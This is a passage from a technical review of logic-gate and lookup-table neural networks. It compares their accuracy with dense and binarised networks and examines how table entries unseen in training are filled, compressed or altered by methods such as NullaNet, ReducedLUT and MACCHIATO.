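A dense network without convolutions is also a weak baseline for classifying photographs. Fojcik and colleagues' single layer of 8,000 gates outscored one on CIFAR-10, even though no gate took more than two input bits. A better baseline is the binarised convolutional network that Wang and colleagues built partly from tables, which scored 84.8%. Its signals are one bit wide, but adders let each neuron combine many of them.

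### Hundreds of classes

Brändle and colleagues also tested whether gate networks can handle many classes, using an artificial dataset in which each class fixes between 5 and 40 of 784 input bits and leaves the others random. A dense network with 512 neurons per layer stayed above 86% accuracy up to 100 classes but fell to about 50% at 1,000. A gate network with 256,000 gates per layer was more accurate than the dense network up to 300 classes and also at 2,000, where each class had only 32 outputs. Changing the number of outputs between 16,000 and 256,000 hardly affected accuracy, so counting the outputs at the end is not what limits it.

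This dataset suits gate networks because each fixed bit is separate evidence for a class, and a count can add up such evidence. But on ImageNet-32, a set of ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, the gate network came close to the dense one only for up to 100 classes. With more classes, no setting of the gate network matched the dense one. Doubling the layer width to 512,000 gates brought no significant improvement.

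Brändle and colleagues suggest that the gates receive information from too little of the image. After six layers of two-input gates, an output can depend on at most 64 of the 9,216 input bits, or 0.7%, compared with 8% in the artificial dataset. With 1,000 classes, each class score counts 256 such outputs and can draw on most of the image, but no single output can detect a pattern involving more than 64 bits. Wider layers do not change that limit, which is consistent with the failure of the 512,000-gate version.

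A third dataset combines fairly simple grayscale images of handwritten digits, letters, Japanese characters and clothing into 67 classes. The best gate network scored 83.4% and the dense network 83.5%, so the number of classes alone does not explain the deficit on ImageNet-32.

### Convolutional and deeper networks

Convolutions improve the accuracy of gate networks. In Brändle and colleagues' tests, they raised accuracy above the best obtained by adjusting τ, from 54.7% to 65.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.9% to 31.0% on CIFAR-100. On the 67-class dataset, the convolutional version reached 88.3%, almost five points above the dense network. Its CIFAR-10 score is about 20 points below that of Wang and colleagues' binarised network. A larger convolutional gate network might score higher, since Brändle and colleagues used a medium-sized model for CIFAR and kept the larger one for ImageNet-32.

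The design in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (2026) shows how convolutions remove the limit on reach. The encoder applies 31 thresholds to each of the three colour values, giving 93 bits per pixel. The network then has four stages, each of which works in two steps:

1. At every position, a tree of two-input gates, three levels deep, reads eight signals from a 3 × 3 window and outputs one bit.
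2. An OR combines the tree's outputs at four neighbouring positions, which halves the height and width of the image.

One output of a stage can therefore depend on 4 × 8 = 32 signals from the stage before. After four stages, up to 32⁴ (about a million) paths connect an output to the 95,232 input bits, and the windows cover the whole image. Many of these paths lead to the same bits, but the small number of inputs per gate no longer restricts an output to a tiny part of the image.

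Adding more layers is less reliable. An and colleagues measured how CIFAR-10 accuracy changed with the number of gates as they added layers at a fixed width of 12,000 or 128,000. Randomly wired networks gained little and eventually became less accurate, while networks with An and colleagues' direct connections to the input kept improving at both widths. They caution that this does not prove that depth is better than width for the same number of gates. They compared only gate networks, so the results do not show how close the deeper ones come to the accuracy of a dense network.

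### Translation and text

There is little evidence on language tasks. Researchers have trained a recurrent gate network, which processes a sentence word by word, to translate from English to German on the standard WMT'14 dataset. Brändle and colleagues say it performs comparably to networks built from gated recurrent units (GRUs), and Mommen and colleagues call it competitive with conventional methods. GRUs are an older design than the transformers behind current language models, so matching them is little evidence of how large the gap to current translation systems is.

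Li and colleagues did use a transformer, DistilGPT2, as the baseline in their experiment with tweets. Their circuit scored eight points lower, but part of the gap came from conversion errors that complete tables would avoid. Bührer and colleagues consider it an open question whether table networks can work at the scale of large language models.

### Published and retrained accuracy

Even for a single method, reported accuracies can differ by more than many of the gaps between sparse and dense networks. Bührer and colleagues retrained six methods with one shared recipe. These are their best MNIST results for five of them:

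| Method | Retrained | Tables or gates per layer | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiable weightless | 87.11% | 4,000 | 97.80–98.77% |
| Logic gates | 93.68% | 64,000 | 97.69–98.47% |
| LILogicNet | 95.73% | 64,000 | 97.96–98.95% |
| NeuraLUT | 96.03% | 64,000 | 96.0% |
| PolyLUT | 96.22% | 64,000 | 96.0–97.5% |

The differentiable weightless network loses more than ten points of accuracy. The shared recipe, which replaces the method's own training schedule and calibration of input thresholds, is a more likely cause than the network's width. Memory limits kept the network to 4,000 tables per layer, but Mommen and colleagues reached 98.88% with half as many six-input tables and equally unrestricted wiring, so width cannot be the main reason.

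The logic-gate networks also differ in depth. The published 98.47% comes from a network with 384,000 gates, three times as many as the retrained version has. Brändle and colleagues' network also has 384,000 gates, in six layers, and scores 98.31% with a suitable temperature.

Temperature may also have affected the retrained networks, though nobody has tested this explanation. Bührer and colleagues compute the training error from the raw class scores. If this means they do not divide the counts by τ, some of their wide networks may have trained poorly for the same reason as Brändle and colleagues' τ = 1 network. The effect cannot have been as severe, since Bührer and colleagues' gate network scored 51.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 37.8% for the τ = 1 network.

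Some gaps disappear when the comparison uses the same version of a method. Published CIFAR-10 results for logic gate networks range from 51.27% to 62.14%. Bührer and colleagues retrained the small version, which has three thresholds per colour value, rather than the large one, which has 31. Their network's 51.73% is about 10 points below the upper figure, but it agrees with the lower end of the range.

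The retrained NeuraLUT matches the published 96.0% almost exactly, but this agreement may be misleading because the two networks are very different. Cassidy and colleagues list a NeuraLUT model for MNIST with 566 tables of 4,096 entries each, whereas the retrained network has 128,000 tables of 16 entries. The shared recipe may have reduced accuracy, with the larger number of tables making up for the loss.

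## Table entries that training never reaches

An accuracy score depends only on the table entries that the test examples address. A large table has many other entries, most of which the training examples never address either. Each of these entries still holds a 0 or a 1, and a rule read from the complete table has to cover them all.

Logic designers sort table entries into three sets. The ON-set contains entries that must be 1, the OFF-set those that must be 0, and the don't-care set those that may take either value. A table with ten don't-care entries can be completed in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and synthesis can use whichever gives the smallest circuit. This choice is harmless as long as either value really is acceptable for those entries.

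### Three reasons for treating an entry as free

Earlier layers may be unable to produce some of a table's input combinations. Suppose a table reads two signals, *a* AND *b* and *a* OR *b*. The first is never on without the second, so no input can address entry 10, where the first is on and the second is off. *External Don't Cares in Logic Synthesis* (Lee, Riener and De Micheli, 2023) calls such an impossible combination a satisfiability don't-care.

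An entry is also free if its output cannot affect the network's result; such entries are called observability don't-cares. Suppose a table reads a signal *c*, and its output goes only to an AND gate whose other input is also *c*. When *c* is 0, the gate outputs 0 whatever the table outputs, so the half of the table's entries with *c* = 0 are free.

Both kinds are provably safe to change, because the proof covers every possible network input, not just those in a dataset. But it assumes the rest of the network stays the same. Mishchenko and Brayton (2007), in *SAT-Based Complete Don't-Care Computation for Network Optimization*, warn that changing several tables independently can produce wrong outputs. For example, if two identical tables feed an OR gate, either one can output 0 instead of 1 because the other still turns the gate on. If both change, the result is wrong. Mishchenko and Brayton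 therefore recompute the free entries after each change.

One method finds the entries that matter by comparing the network with a copy in which one table's output is inverted. If some network input makes the two results differ, the entry it addresses in that table matters. Random inputs quickly reveal many such entries. A satisfiability solver, a program that searches for an input meeting given conditions or proves that none exists, then finds the rest. The solver lists entries one at a time, so the method suits tables with up to about ten inputs.

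The third reason is that an input combination does not occur in the training data. It may still occur later, because the training set is only a sample of the inputs the network may receive. Lee and colleagues allow for external don't-cares, which come from the network's surroundings and have to be supplied by the designer, but these are meant to be reliable. A thermometer encoder provides such a guarantee because it never produces certain combinations of bits.

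The safe kinds are of limited use in the first layer of an image network. If each pixel supplies one bit, every pattern of bits is a possible input, including pure noise, so an entry cannot be proved unreachable just because no sensible picture would address it.

### How much of a table the data can reach

In a network without convolutions, each training example addresses one entry per table, so the 60,000 MNIST training images can reach at most 60,000 entries in any table. The last column of this table assumes that every address is equally likely.

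| Address bits | Entries | Images per entry | Most entries reachable | Expected share reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4,096 | 14.6 | 100% | practically 100% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 3.7 | 100% | 97% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 0.92 | 91.6% | 60% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.057 | 5.7% | 5.6% |

A neuron in NullaNet's dense layers would need a table with 100 input bits, which has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ entries. The training images could reach at most a fraction of about 5 × 10⁻²⁶ of them.

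Real images produce some addresses far more often than others, so training can miss many entries even in a 12-bit table, which is small enough to fill completely. Suppose each of the 12 bits is on in a tenth of the images, independently of the others. Each address with six bits on then has a probability of about 5 in 10 million, and 60,000 images should reach only about 990 of the 4,096 entries. Correlation between bits reduces coverage further. If the bits come from six pairs of neighbouring pixels that always agree, only 64 addresses occur. A table that reads only blank border pixels uses a single entry.

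Published measurements of coverage are hard to find. Cassidy and colleagues recorded which entries the training data reached in three NeuraLUT networks, with 12 or 14 address bits per table, but they do not report the share of entries reached. Their jet networks had 800,000 training examples, or about 195 for each entry of a 12-bit table. That would be more than enough to reach every entry if the addresses were evenly spread, so any gaps in those tables must come from the uneven distribution of the signals.

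### What an unseen entry contains

In LogicNets and its relatives, the trained formula fills in the unseen entries. For example, if address 111 never occurs in training for the three-input neuron from the beginning, with weights 1.4, 0.6 and −0.7 and bias −1.0, the formula still gives a sum of 0.3, so the entry is 1. If the second weight were 0.1 instead of 0.6, the other seven entries would stay the same, but entry 111 would become 0. The entry therefore depends on the exact weight that training produced, which the other seven entries do not determine.

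Wider weighted sums usually leave less to chance in the entries that training never reaches. A few well-chosen entries determine the whole table, so the training data may also determine many unseen entries. Polynomials and hidden networks can produce more functions, so the seen entries constrain the unseen ones less.

If a directly trained table receives exact bits during training, only the addressed entry affects the output. Entries that no training example addresses therefore never change, and their final bits are their rounded starting values. Mommen and colleagues instead pass values between 0 and 1 through the network during training. If three inputs are each 0.9, address 111 gets a weight of 0.729, but 110, 101 and 011 each get 0.081 and so receive small updates. Examples that address neighbouring entries can thus train an entry that no example addresses after rounding. In WARP, the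 entries share coefficients, so updates for seen entries also change unseen ones.

Classical n-tuple memories such as WiSARD address each table with a group of *n* input bits. Training sets the addressed entries to 1 and leaves the rest at 0. WiSARD keeps a separate set of tables for each class and trains it only on examples of that class, so a 0 means that no training example of the class had that combination of bits. A new input goes to all the sets, and WiSARD picks the class with the most tables outputting 1. If logic synthesis treated the unseen entries as don't-cares, it could turn every table into a constant 1, and the classes would become indistinguishable.

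N-tuple tables can be too small to distinguish classes. A four-bit table has only 16 entries, and thousands of images of one digit may set nearly all of them to 1. If the images of every other digit do the same, the table is little help in telling the digits apart. One remedy is to store counts instead of bits and ignore entries that only a few examples have addressed.

NullaNet leaves its unseen entries to the logic minimiser, which, according to Nazemi and colleagues, typically gives them the value of nearby seen entries.

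### Networks that only count examples

The simplest way to fill unseen entries is with random bits. Chatterjee (2018) did this in *Learning and Memorization*, which tested whether a network that only memorises can generalise. Each table counts how often each address occurs with label 0 and with label 1, and stores the more frequent label. Ties, including entries with no examples, get a random bit. The wiring is random, and the method uses no gradients. Every table is trained to predict the final label. The network learns one layer at a time, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs.

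Chatterjee illustrates the benefit of small tables with seven examples of three bits each. A single three-input table leaves four of its eight entries unseen. A network of three two-input tables fits the examples equally well and leaves only one entry unseen in each table.

His main task was to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in MNIST images with one-bit pixels, where random guessing is right half the time. The networks had five hidden layers of 1,024 tables and a single output table. He varied the number of inputs per table and also trained each network on randomly shuffled labels. The second column below is the number of training images, 60,000, divided by the number of entries in each table.

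| Inputs per table | Images per entry | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training accuracy, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15,000 | 66% | 66% | 51% |
| 4 | 3,750 | 81% | 81% | 53% |
| 6 | 938 | 85% | 86% | 55% |
| 8 | 234 | 89% | 87% | 60% |
| 10 | 59 | 94% | 89% | 69% |
| 12 | 15 | 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 14 | 3.7 | 100% | 83% | 92% |
| 16 | 0.9 | 100% | 66% | 98% |

Test accuracy peaks at 12 inputs and then falls sharply, just as the number of images per entry gets small. Unseen entries probably contribute to the fall, since a test image that addresses one gets a random bit. Entries with only one or two training examples also lower accuracy, because they store whatever labels those examples happened to have. The shuffled-label results show how much the larger tables can memorise this way. Chatterjee does not report how often test images addressed unseen entries, so the two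 effects cannot be separated.

Small tables become useful when they are stacked in layers. In the eight-input network, first-layer tables predicted the label correctly for 61% of the training images on average, and fifth-layer tables for 88%. A table can always copy its best input, so on the training data it is never less accurate than any of its inputs. The network with two inputs per table scored low partly because six layers of such tables connect the output to at most 64 pixels. On the easier task of telling two digits apart, networks of two-input tables kept improving up to 32 hidden layers.

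The best number of inputs per table depends on the task. In another test, networks had to decide whether a point, given as 20 bits, lay inside a circle. The 5,000 training points covered less than 0.5% of the possible inputs. Networks of ten-input tables memorised these points but failed on the others, while networks of two-input tables learned a slightly simplified shape and classified almost all of the other points correctly.

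The filling rule may also matter. A nearest-neighbour classifier also stores its examples, but it gives a new image the label of the most similar stored one. It scored 97% on the MNIST task, compared with 90% for the best table network and 98% for a convolutional network. On a similar two-way split of CIFAR-10, with one bit per colour value, the table network and the nearest-neighbour classifier both scored 63%, and the convolutional network scored 71%. Pixel similarity helps less on CIFAR-10 because it is a poor guide to what a photograph shows.

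### A guarantee for partly seen tables

The seen entries can determine the unseen ones only if something restricts the possible functions. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, assume that few of the input bits matter. Their method, MACCHIATO, starts by predicting 0 everywhere and then corrects its errors in stages:

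1. For each input bit, it looks for pairs of training inputs that differ only in that bit. The bit's influence is the share of these pairs in which the current prediction is wrong for one input and right for the other.
2. It keeps the K most influential bits and builds a table with 2^K entries. Each entry records whether the prediction is wrong for most of the examples at that address. Unseen and tied entries become don't-cares.
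3. Espresso, a standard program for simplifying logic, turns this table into a short sum of products.
4. Wherever this rule outputs 1, the method flips the prediction. It then starts again with the remaining errors.

The finished rules can be converted exactly into an ordinary ReLU network, so the network gives the same outputs as the rules. Showing that the rules are right for unseen inputs requires a separate argument.

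Let B be the number of input bits, T the number of training examples and m the maximum number of stages. If the errors at every stage depend on at most S bits, with S no larger than K, then the share of wrong entries in the whole table is at most

C × √(m × (2^S + S × ln(eB/S) + ln(m/δ)) / T).

The theorem does not specify the constant C. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, minus the probability that the influence estimates are too inaccurate. It assumes that the inputs are uniformly random, each stage uses fresh examples, and the influences are far enough apart to identify the right bits. An extension covers other input distributions.

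The number of examples needed therefore grows with 2^S, the size of the small table, and hardly depends on 2^B, the size of the full table. With S = 8, one stage and δ = 0.05, raising B from 15 to 1,000 requires only about 12% more examples for the same bound. But the bound is too loose to predict accuracy. With B = 15, 1,000 examples and C = 1, it limits the error only to 52%, which is worse than guessing.

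Finding the right bits may be the harder part, and the bound assumes these are already known. With T random examples of B bits, each bit has about T²/2^(B+1) pairs that differ only in that bit. For 4,000 examples of 23 bits, that is about one pair per bit. With 40 bits, one pair per bit would take about 1.5 million examples. Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove that influences can be estimated from a moderate number of pairs, but their proof assumes that the learner receives such pairs directly.

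They tested the method on random functions, choosing the relevant bits at random and filling in the table for those bits by coin flips. They compared it with a ReLU network of the same depth and hidden width, trained by gradient descent, and with Espresso applied once to the whole table. The third column below is the number of training examples divided by the number of possible settings of the relevant bits.

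| Relevant bits | K | Examples per relevant combination | Entries seen | MACCHIATO | Trained network | Espresso alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 12 | 6 | 3.9 | 24% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 96.5% |
| 6 of 12 | 4 | 15.6 | 24% | 84.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 of 15 | 6 | 15.6 | 12% | 83.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 of 20 | 6 | 15.6 | 0.4% | 76.3% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 8 of 23 | 6 | 15.6 | 0.05% | 60.7% | 93.2% | 100% |
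| 8 of 12 | 6 | 2.0 | 12% | 79.8% | 72.1% | 77.8% |
| 8 of 15 | 6 | 2.0 | 1.5% | 69.1% | 62.5% | 65.1% |
| 8 of 15 | 8 | 3.9 | 3.1% | 99.3% | 72.7% | 83.9% |
| 15 of 20 | 10 | 1.0 | 3.1% | 60.6% | 57.7% | 57.1% |
| 8 of 20 | 6 | 4,096 | 100% | 91.8% | 100% | no result in 3 hours |
| 10 of 21 | 8 | 2,048 | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | no result in 3 hours |

The trained network beat MACCHIATO in seven of the eleven settings, though Espresso alone did at least as well as the network in five of those seven. The network did well even when it had seen only 0.4% of the entries, because the examples still covered each combination of the relevant bits about 16 times. The share of the table seen in training is therefore a poor measure of how well a network can fill in the rest. MACCHIATO won only where each relevant combination had one to four examples.

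The guarantee's main condition holds only in the setting where K equals the number of relevant bits. In the others, the first stage already has to correct a function of more than K bits. Where the condition holds, MACCHIATO reached 99.3%, compared with 72.7% for the trained network. About 2% of the 256 combinations of the relevant bits should be missing from 1,000 random examples. Their values are random, so any method gets about half of them wrong. Even a learner that knew the relevant bits would therefore score about 99%, so MACCHIATO is practically at the limit.

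More data did not fully make up for too small a K. In the last two settings, the training data included every table entry. The trained network reproduced the table perfectly after 8 and 25 seconds, while MACCHIATO took 14 and 30 minutes and still got 8% to 10% of the entries wrong.

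## What happens when unseen entries are changed

Changing a table's unseen entries can't alter any output on the training data, and it can make the circuit much smaller. Several research groups have therefore overwritten these entries to save hardware and then measured test accuracy.

The network's outputs on the training examples stay the same even if the unseen entries in every table change at once. A training example addresses only seen entries in the first layer, so that layer's outputs don't change. The second layer then receives the same addresses, and so on up to the final output. Accuracy can therefore change only on new inputs.

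### NullaNet's incomplete tables

Nazemi and colleagues designed NullaNet for neurons with far too many inputs to tabulate. They first train a network with one-bit signals and then convert its neurons in four steps:

1. They run the training images through the network and record each neuron's input bits and output.
2. They sort the recorded combinations into an ON-set and an OFF-set and treat all others as don't-cares.
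3. A minimiser looks for a sum of products that outputs 1 on the whole ON-set and 0 on the whole OFF-set, using as few ANDs as possible and as few inputs per AND as possible.
4. Synthesis software finds logic that several neurons in a layer have in common and builds it only once.

The three-input neuron from the beginning shows how this can change a function. If address 111 never occurs in training, the ON-set is 100 and 110, and the other five addresses form the OFF-set. The shortest rule that fits them is x₁ AND NOT x₃, which outputs 0 at address 111, where the trained formula outputs 1.

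Brudermueller, Shung and colleagues (2020), in *Making Logic Learnable With Neural Networks*, explain why a minimiser tends to give unseen entries the values of nearby recorded ones. An AND that includes every input matches one address. Removing an input doubles the number of matching addresses, and the added ones differ from the original only in the removed bits. The minimiser can remove an input as long as the resulting AND matches nothing in the OFF-set. Without this step, the circuit would only memorise the recorded entries, with one AND for each recorded 1 and an output of 0 for every other address.

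Nazemi and colleagues converted two of the three hidden layers in a dense MNIST network and one of the two convolutional layers in another network. The remaining layers still used ordinary arithmetic.

| Network | Inputs per converted neuron | Accuracy before | After | Errors in 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100 | 96.89% | 97.01% | 311 → 299 |
| Convolutional | 90 | 98.21% | 97.92% | 179 → 208 |

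The changes of +0.12 and −0.29 points are small, but we can't tell from them how many individual answers changed. The convolutional network's 29 additional errors would be clear evidence of harm if 29 answers became wrong and none became right, but they could easily be chance if 229 became wrong and 200 became right.

The dense network still tests the filled entries, because its test images must look them up constantly. In *New Stories on the Structural Bias in Logic Synthesis*, Fišer and Schmidt synthesised a similar MNIST network with 100 inputs per neuron. Its tables have 60,000 specified rows, as many as there are training images. If those rows are all different, every training image produces its own 100-bit pattern, and a new image will almost never match a recorded one. The values the minimiser filled in were therefore about as good as the trained formula on new images of the same kind.

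The two converted dense layers take up about a quarter of a large FPGA. Doing the same calculations in parallel with 32-bit arithmetic would take about 97 times as much logic.

### Different ways to fill the same table

The recorded rows leave so much freedom that the result depends heavily on the software settings. Fišer and Schmidt used Espresso to minimise two layers of their network, which together had 200 neurons. They varied only how many neurons Espresso processed together, then passed its output to a second synthesis program.

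| Neurons minimised together | Different ANDs | Two-input gates in the final circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,309 | 57,708 |
| 5 | 16,932 | 75,290 |
| 10 | 16,270 | 92,895 |
| 25 | 15,129 | 140,360 |

All four circuits give the same outputs on the recorded rows, but their outputs can differ on other rows. Processing neurons together gives the fewest ANDs, because the neurons can share them, but it more than doubles the number of gates in the final circuit. Fišer and Schmidt suspect that the shared ANDs are a poor starting point for the second program.

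Copying similar entries also fails for some functions. Take the parity of three bits, with address 111 unseen. The correct value is 1, because three ones is an odd number. All three addresses that differ from 111 in one bit contain 0, and the recorded 1s at 001, 010 and 100 cannot be merged with 111 into a larger AND, so Espresso would leave the entry at 0. A program that compares the two halves of the table would get it right, because wherever both halves are known, the entries with x₁ = 1 are the opposite of those with x₁ = 0. The entry at 011 is 0, so the missing entry should be 1.

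In *Accuracy recovery*, Costamagna and De Micheli (2023) use comparisons like this one to build circuits from partly specified functions. They call entries missing from the specification "don't knows" rather than don't-cares, because each has a correct value that nobody has recorded and that the software should try to infer. Two halves of a large table with few recorded rows often share hardly any known rows, so a comparison can succeed merely because nothing contradicts it. Their method therefore also uses mutual information, a statistical measure of how much one signal reveals about another.

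The method can start from an approximate circuit that gets some of the training rows wrong and convert it into one that gets every row right. On a binary version of MNIST, it reached 95.73% test accuracy, compared with 92.76% for the best earlier result from approximate logic synthesis. These circuits are built directly from examples, without a trained neuron to supply the missing values, so how the software fills in those values matters more.

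### CompressedLUT and ReducedLUT

Cassidy and colleagues start from complete tables and change only some of the unseen entries. Their method, ReducedLUT, extends CompressedLUT, a program by Khataei and Bazargan that shrinks a table without changing any entry. CompressedLUT divides a table into equal sub-tables by the leading address bits. It stores the smallest value of each sub-table separately and subtracts it from the others. It then looks for sub-tables that it can derive from another by shifting the other's binary numbers to the right, which halves them and rounds down.

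Here is a small invented example with four address bits and four-bit outputs. The asterisk marks an unseen entry.

| Leading address bits | Outputs | Smallest | Remainders | How to derive them from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 5, 11, 9, 7 | 5 | 0, 6, 4, 2 | – |
| 01 | 2, 5, 4, 3 | 2 | 0, 3, 2, 1 | Shift by one |
| 10 | 8, 9, 9, 8 | 8 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | Shift by two |
| 11 | 1, 4, 7*, 2 | 1 | 0, 3, 6, 1 | Not possible |

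CompressedLUT has to store the first and last rows of remainders, along with the smallest values, the shifts and a pointer to the right row. Together these take 52 bits instead of the original 64. ReducedLUT can change the unseen 7 to a 3, which makes the last row of remainders 0, 3, 2, 1. This is the first row shifted by one, so the total falls to 36 bits. The circuit also needs a shifter and an adder to reconstruct the outputs.

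For a trained network, ReducedLUT works as follows:

1. It runs the training data through the network and marks every entry that no example addresses as free.
2. It compresses each table as CompressedLUT would, which gives a list of sub-tables that have to be stored.
3. It takes the stored sub-table from which the fewest others are derived and tries to change its free entries so that another stored sub-table can generate it.
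4. It then finds a new source for every sub-table that depended on the old one, changing their free entries if necessary.
5. If the number of stored sub-tables has not fallen, it restores the original values. Otherwise, it locks the entries it used and continues with the next sub-table.

The program repeats the search with different sub-table sizes and keeps the best result. It leaves a sub-table unchanged if it has more dependants than a setting called exiguity allows.

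Cassidy and colleagues applied both methods to three NeuraLUT networks. As a control, they filled the free entries with random values. The ReducedLUT results below use the highest exiguity setting, 250.

| | Smaller jets | Larger jets | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUTs, original | 4,387 | 95,251 | 53,548 |
| LUTs, CompressedLUT | 3,299 | 61,278 | 51,831 |
| LUTs, ReducedLUT | 2,786 | 58,409 | 47,484 |
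| Total reduction | 36% | 39% | 11% |
| Accuracy, original | 72.525% | 74.906% | 95.760% |
| Accuracy, ReducedLUT | 72.525% | 74.904% | 95.750% |
| Accuracy, random values | 72.494% | 74.746% | 95.417% |

Compared with the original networks, ReducedLUT changed the number of correct classifications by four out of 200,000 jets in the larger jet network and by one out of 10,000 images on MNIST. Filling the unseen entries with random values lowered accuracy by 0.03 and 0.16 percentage points in the two jet networks (about 62 and 320 jets) and by 0.34 points on MNIST (about 34 images).

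Most of the reduction on jets comes from CompressedLUT, which doesn't change any entries. In the larger jet network, it provides 92% of the reduction, and changing unseen entries provides the other 8%. Those changes account for about a third of the reduction in the smaller jet network and nearly three-quarters on MNIST. Cassidy and colleagues explain that MNIST tables output only two bits, which leaves little for CompressedLUT to subtract or shift. Compression also lowered the smaller jet network's maximum clock rate from 755 to 409 MHz.

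### Random-looking tables

Free entries help less than one might expect because the tables of these networks have so little regularity. Before ReducedLUT, Miyasaka, Mishchenko and colleagues (2024) studied such random-looking neuron tables. They treated input patterns that were absent from the training data, or very rare in it, as don't-cares, according to Cassidy and colleagues, and then simplified each table as a binary decision diagram, a flowchart that tests one input bit at a time. Two branches can merge if they differ only in free entries. Cassidy and colleagues say many neuron tables are still hard to simplify with this method.

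The smaller jet network shows how irregular the tables can be. It has 32 hidden neurons and five output neurons, with three inputs each. With random wiring, the output neurons should read about 12 of the hidden neurons, so about 17 tables affect the result. Each table has 4,096 four-bit entries and takes 256 LUTs to store, not counting the selectors, so the whole network needs roughly 4,460 LUTs. Ordinary synthesis produced 4,387, so it simplified the tables very little. CompressedLUT still saved a quarter, probably because it treats the four output bits as a number, while ordinary synthesis treats them as separate functions.

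Cassidy and colleagues also cite Miyasaka and colleagues' finding that arbitrary values in unseen entries do not significantly reduce test accuracy. In their own results, random values reduced accuracy by up to a third of a percentage point, which is small but much more than the loss from ReducedLUT.

### Whether simpler tables generalise better

ReducedLUT fills entries without regard to accuracy, yet it lowers accuracy less than random filling does. Cassidy and colleagues suggest explaining this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest account that fits the evidence. A table that compresses well might also give better outputs for new inputs.

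The control experiment can't establish this, because ReducedLUT probably changes far fewer entries than random filling does. ReducedLUT keeps the trained value of every free entry unless changing it helps remove a stored sub-table. Random filling replaces every free entry, and with four-bit outputs it gives 15 out of 16 a different value. ReducedLUT's loss could be smaller because it changes fewer entries. A fairer control would change as many entries as ReducedLUT does, by similar amounts, but without making the table simpler.

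ReducedLUT also never did noticeably better than the trained values, so the experiment shows at most that its changes are harmless on this test data.

The NullaNet results are better evidence for the explanation, since the minimiser chose the value of every free entry and accuracy hardly changed. In Ghoukasian and Kratsios's experiments, Espresso also reconstructed random functions perfectly from a small part of the table, provided that only a few input bits mattered and the examples covered their combinations well. But simplicity helps only if the software's measure of it suits the function. For example, parity is simple as a circuit of XOR gates but not by Espresso's measure.

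ReducedLUT's measure of simplicity is partly arbitrary. Reordering a neuron's input wires leaves its function unchanged but moves entries to other sub-tables. The same function can then compress better or worse, and ReducedLUT may fill its free entries differently. The compressed values are therefore less likely to reflect something real about the data.

### How often test examples reach the changed entries

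The test examples come from the same source as the training examples, so they rarely address entries that the training data missed. Unchanged accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the altered entries do not matter.

One can put a limit on how rarely. Suppose an address occurs with probability p, and there are n training examples. All of them miss the address with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that they miss it and a new example then hits it is

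p × (1 − p)^n.

Suppose a table is trained on n examples, each of which has probability p of addressing a particular entry. The chance that this entry is unseen in training and a new example then addresses it is at most about 1/(e × n), where e is about 2.718. This limit holds for any p, because a common address is unlikely to remain unseen and a rare one is unlikely to come up in the test. For a table with K entries, the chance that a new example addresses an unseen entry is therefore at most about K/(e × n).

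Applied to the three NeuraLUT networks, this gives the following limits:

| Network | Tables | Training examples | Chance per table | Unseen entries addressed per test example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller jets | 37 | 800,000 | at most 0.19% | at most 0.07 |
| Larger jets | 453 | 800,000 | at most 0.19% (first layer 0.75%) | at most 1.6 |
| MNIST | 566 | 60,000 | at most 2.5% | at most 14 |

At least 93% of the test jets for the smaller network should therefore address no unseen entries, so changing those entries could not affect them. The limits are approximate, because the network's weights were fitted to the training examples and its internal signals may behave slightly differently on new ones. The true numbers could be much lower, especially for MNIST. The networks are in the same order in this table as in their losses from random values.

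In NullaNet's dense network, by contrast, the formula gives no useful limit with 100 input bits, and new images probably address unseen entries in almost every converted neuron. Its accuracy is therefore some evidence of how well the minimiser filled those entries, while ReducedLUT's accuracy mostly reflects entries that it left unchanged.

### Random bit flips

Accuracy can be insensitive even to changes in entries the data use all the time. In *From Arithmetic to Logic*, Bacellar and colleagues simulated memory faults by flipping each stored bit with a fixed probability, whether or not the training data had reached it. They tested differentiable weightless networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, spoken keywords and the detection of faulty machine sounds, running about 100 trials at each fault rate.

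| Share of bits flipped | Table networks | Conventional networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | almost no loss | 32-bit and 16-bit networks lose about 62% |
| 10% | about 2% lower accuracy | no better than guessing |
| 20% | about 8% lower accuracy | no better than guessing |
| 50% | no better than guessing | no better than guessing |

The MNIST model stores about 49,000 bits, so a 10% fault rate flips around 4,900 of them. One reason for the difference from a conventional network is that a flipped table entry affects the output only when an input addresses that entry. In a conventional network, a flipped bit in a weight affects every example in which the weight's input is active, and it can make the weight thousands of times larger.

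Many errors also don't change which class has the highest final count. Suppose each class has 200 tables in the last layer, and 120 output 1 for the correct class and 90 for the runner-up. If 10% of the last layer's entries flip, the expected counts are 116 and 92. The expected lead falls from 30 to 24, which is still about four times its typical random variation. At 20%, the expected lead is 18, just over twice its variation, and at 50% it is zero.

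So a network can keep almost the same accuracy with a substantial number of wrong entries, including ones that many inputs address. This makes accuracy a poor test of whether an individual entry matters to its table. Someone reading rules from the tables would find thousands of changes, even though the network classifies nearly as well as before.

Bacellar and colleagues also flipped every bit stored in the tables. In a two-layer network, the first-layer tables then output the opposite of their trained values, so each second-layer table receives the opposite address, such as 101100 instead of 010011. Because the second-layer entries are inverted too, the output is still correct if opposite addresses originally held opposite values. Networks with an even number of layers recovered part of their accuracy, so many tables must have had this symmetry. Some of the opposite addresses may be rare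 in normal use, which would suggest that training also puts sensible values in uncommon entries, but the experiment did not separate seen entries from unseen ones.

### Inputs unlike the training data

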